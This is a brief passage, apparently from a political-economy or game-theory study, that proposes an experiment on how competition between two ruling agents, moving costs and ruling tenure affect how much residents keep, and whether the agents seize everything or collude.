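Such an experiment could test predictions from the earlier calculations. If two agents each take 40 and offer newcomers and existing residents the same terms, competition should lower the take when moving costs 10 a round but not when it costs 25. Agents that rule longer should be less likely to seize everything and more likely to collude. The most useful measure would be how much people keep compared with what they keep under a single agent, because high takes could result either from collusion or from moving being too expensive.
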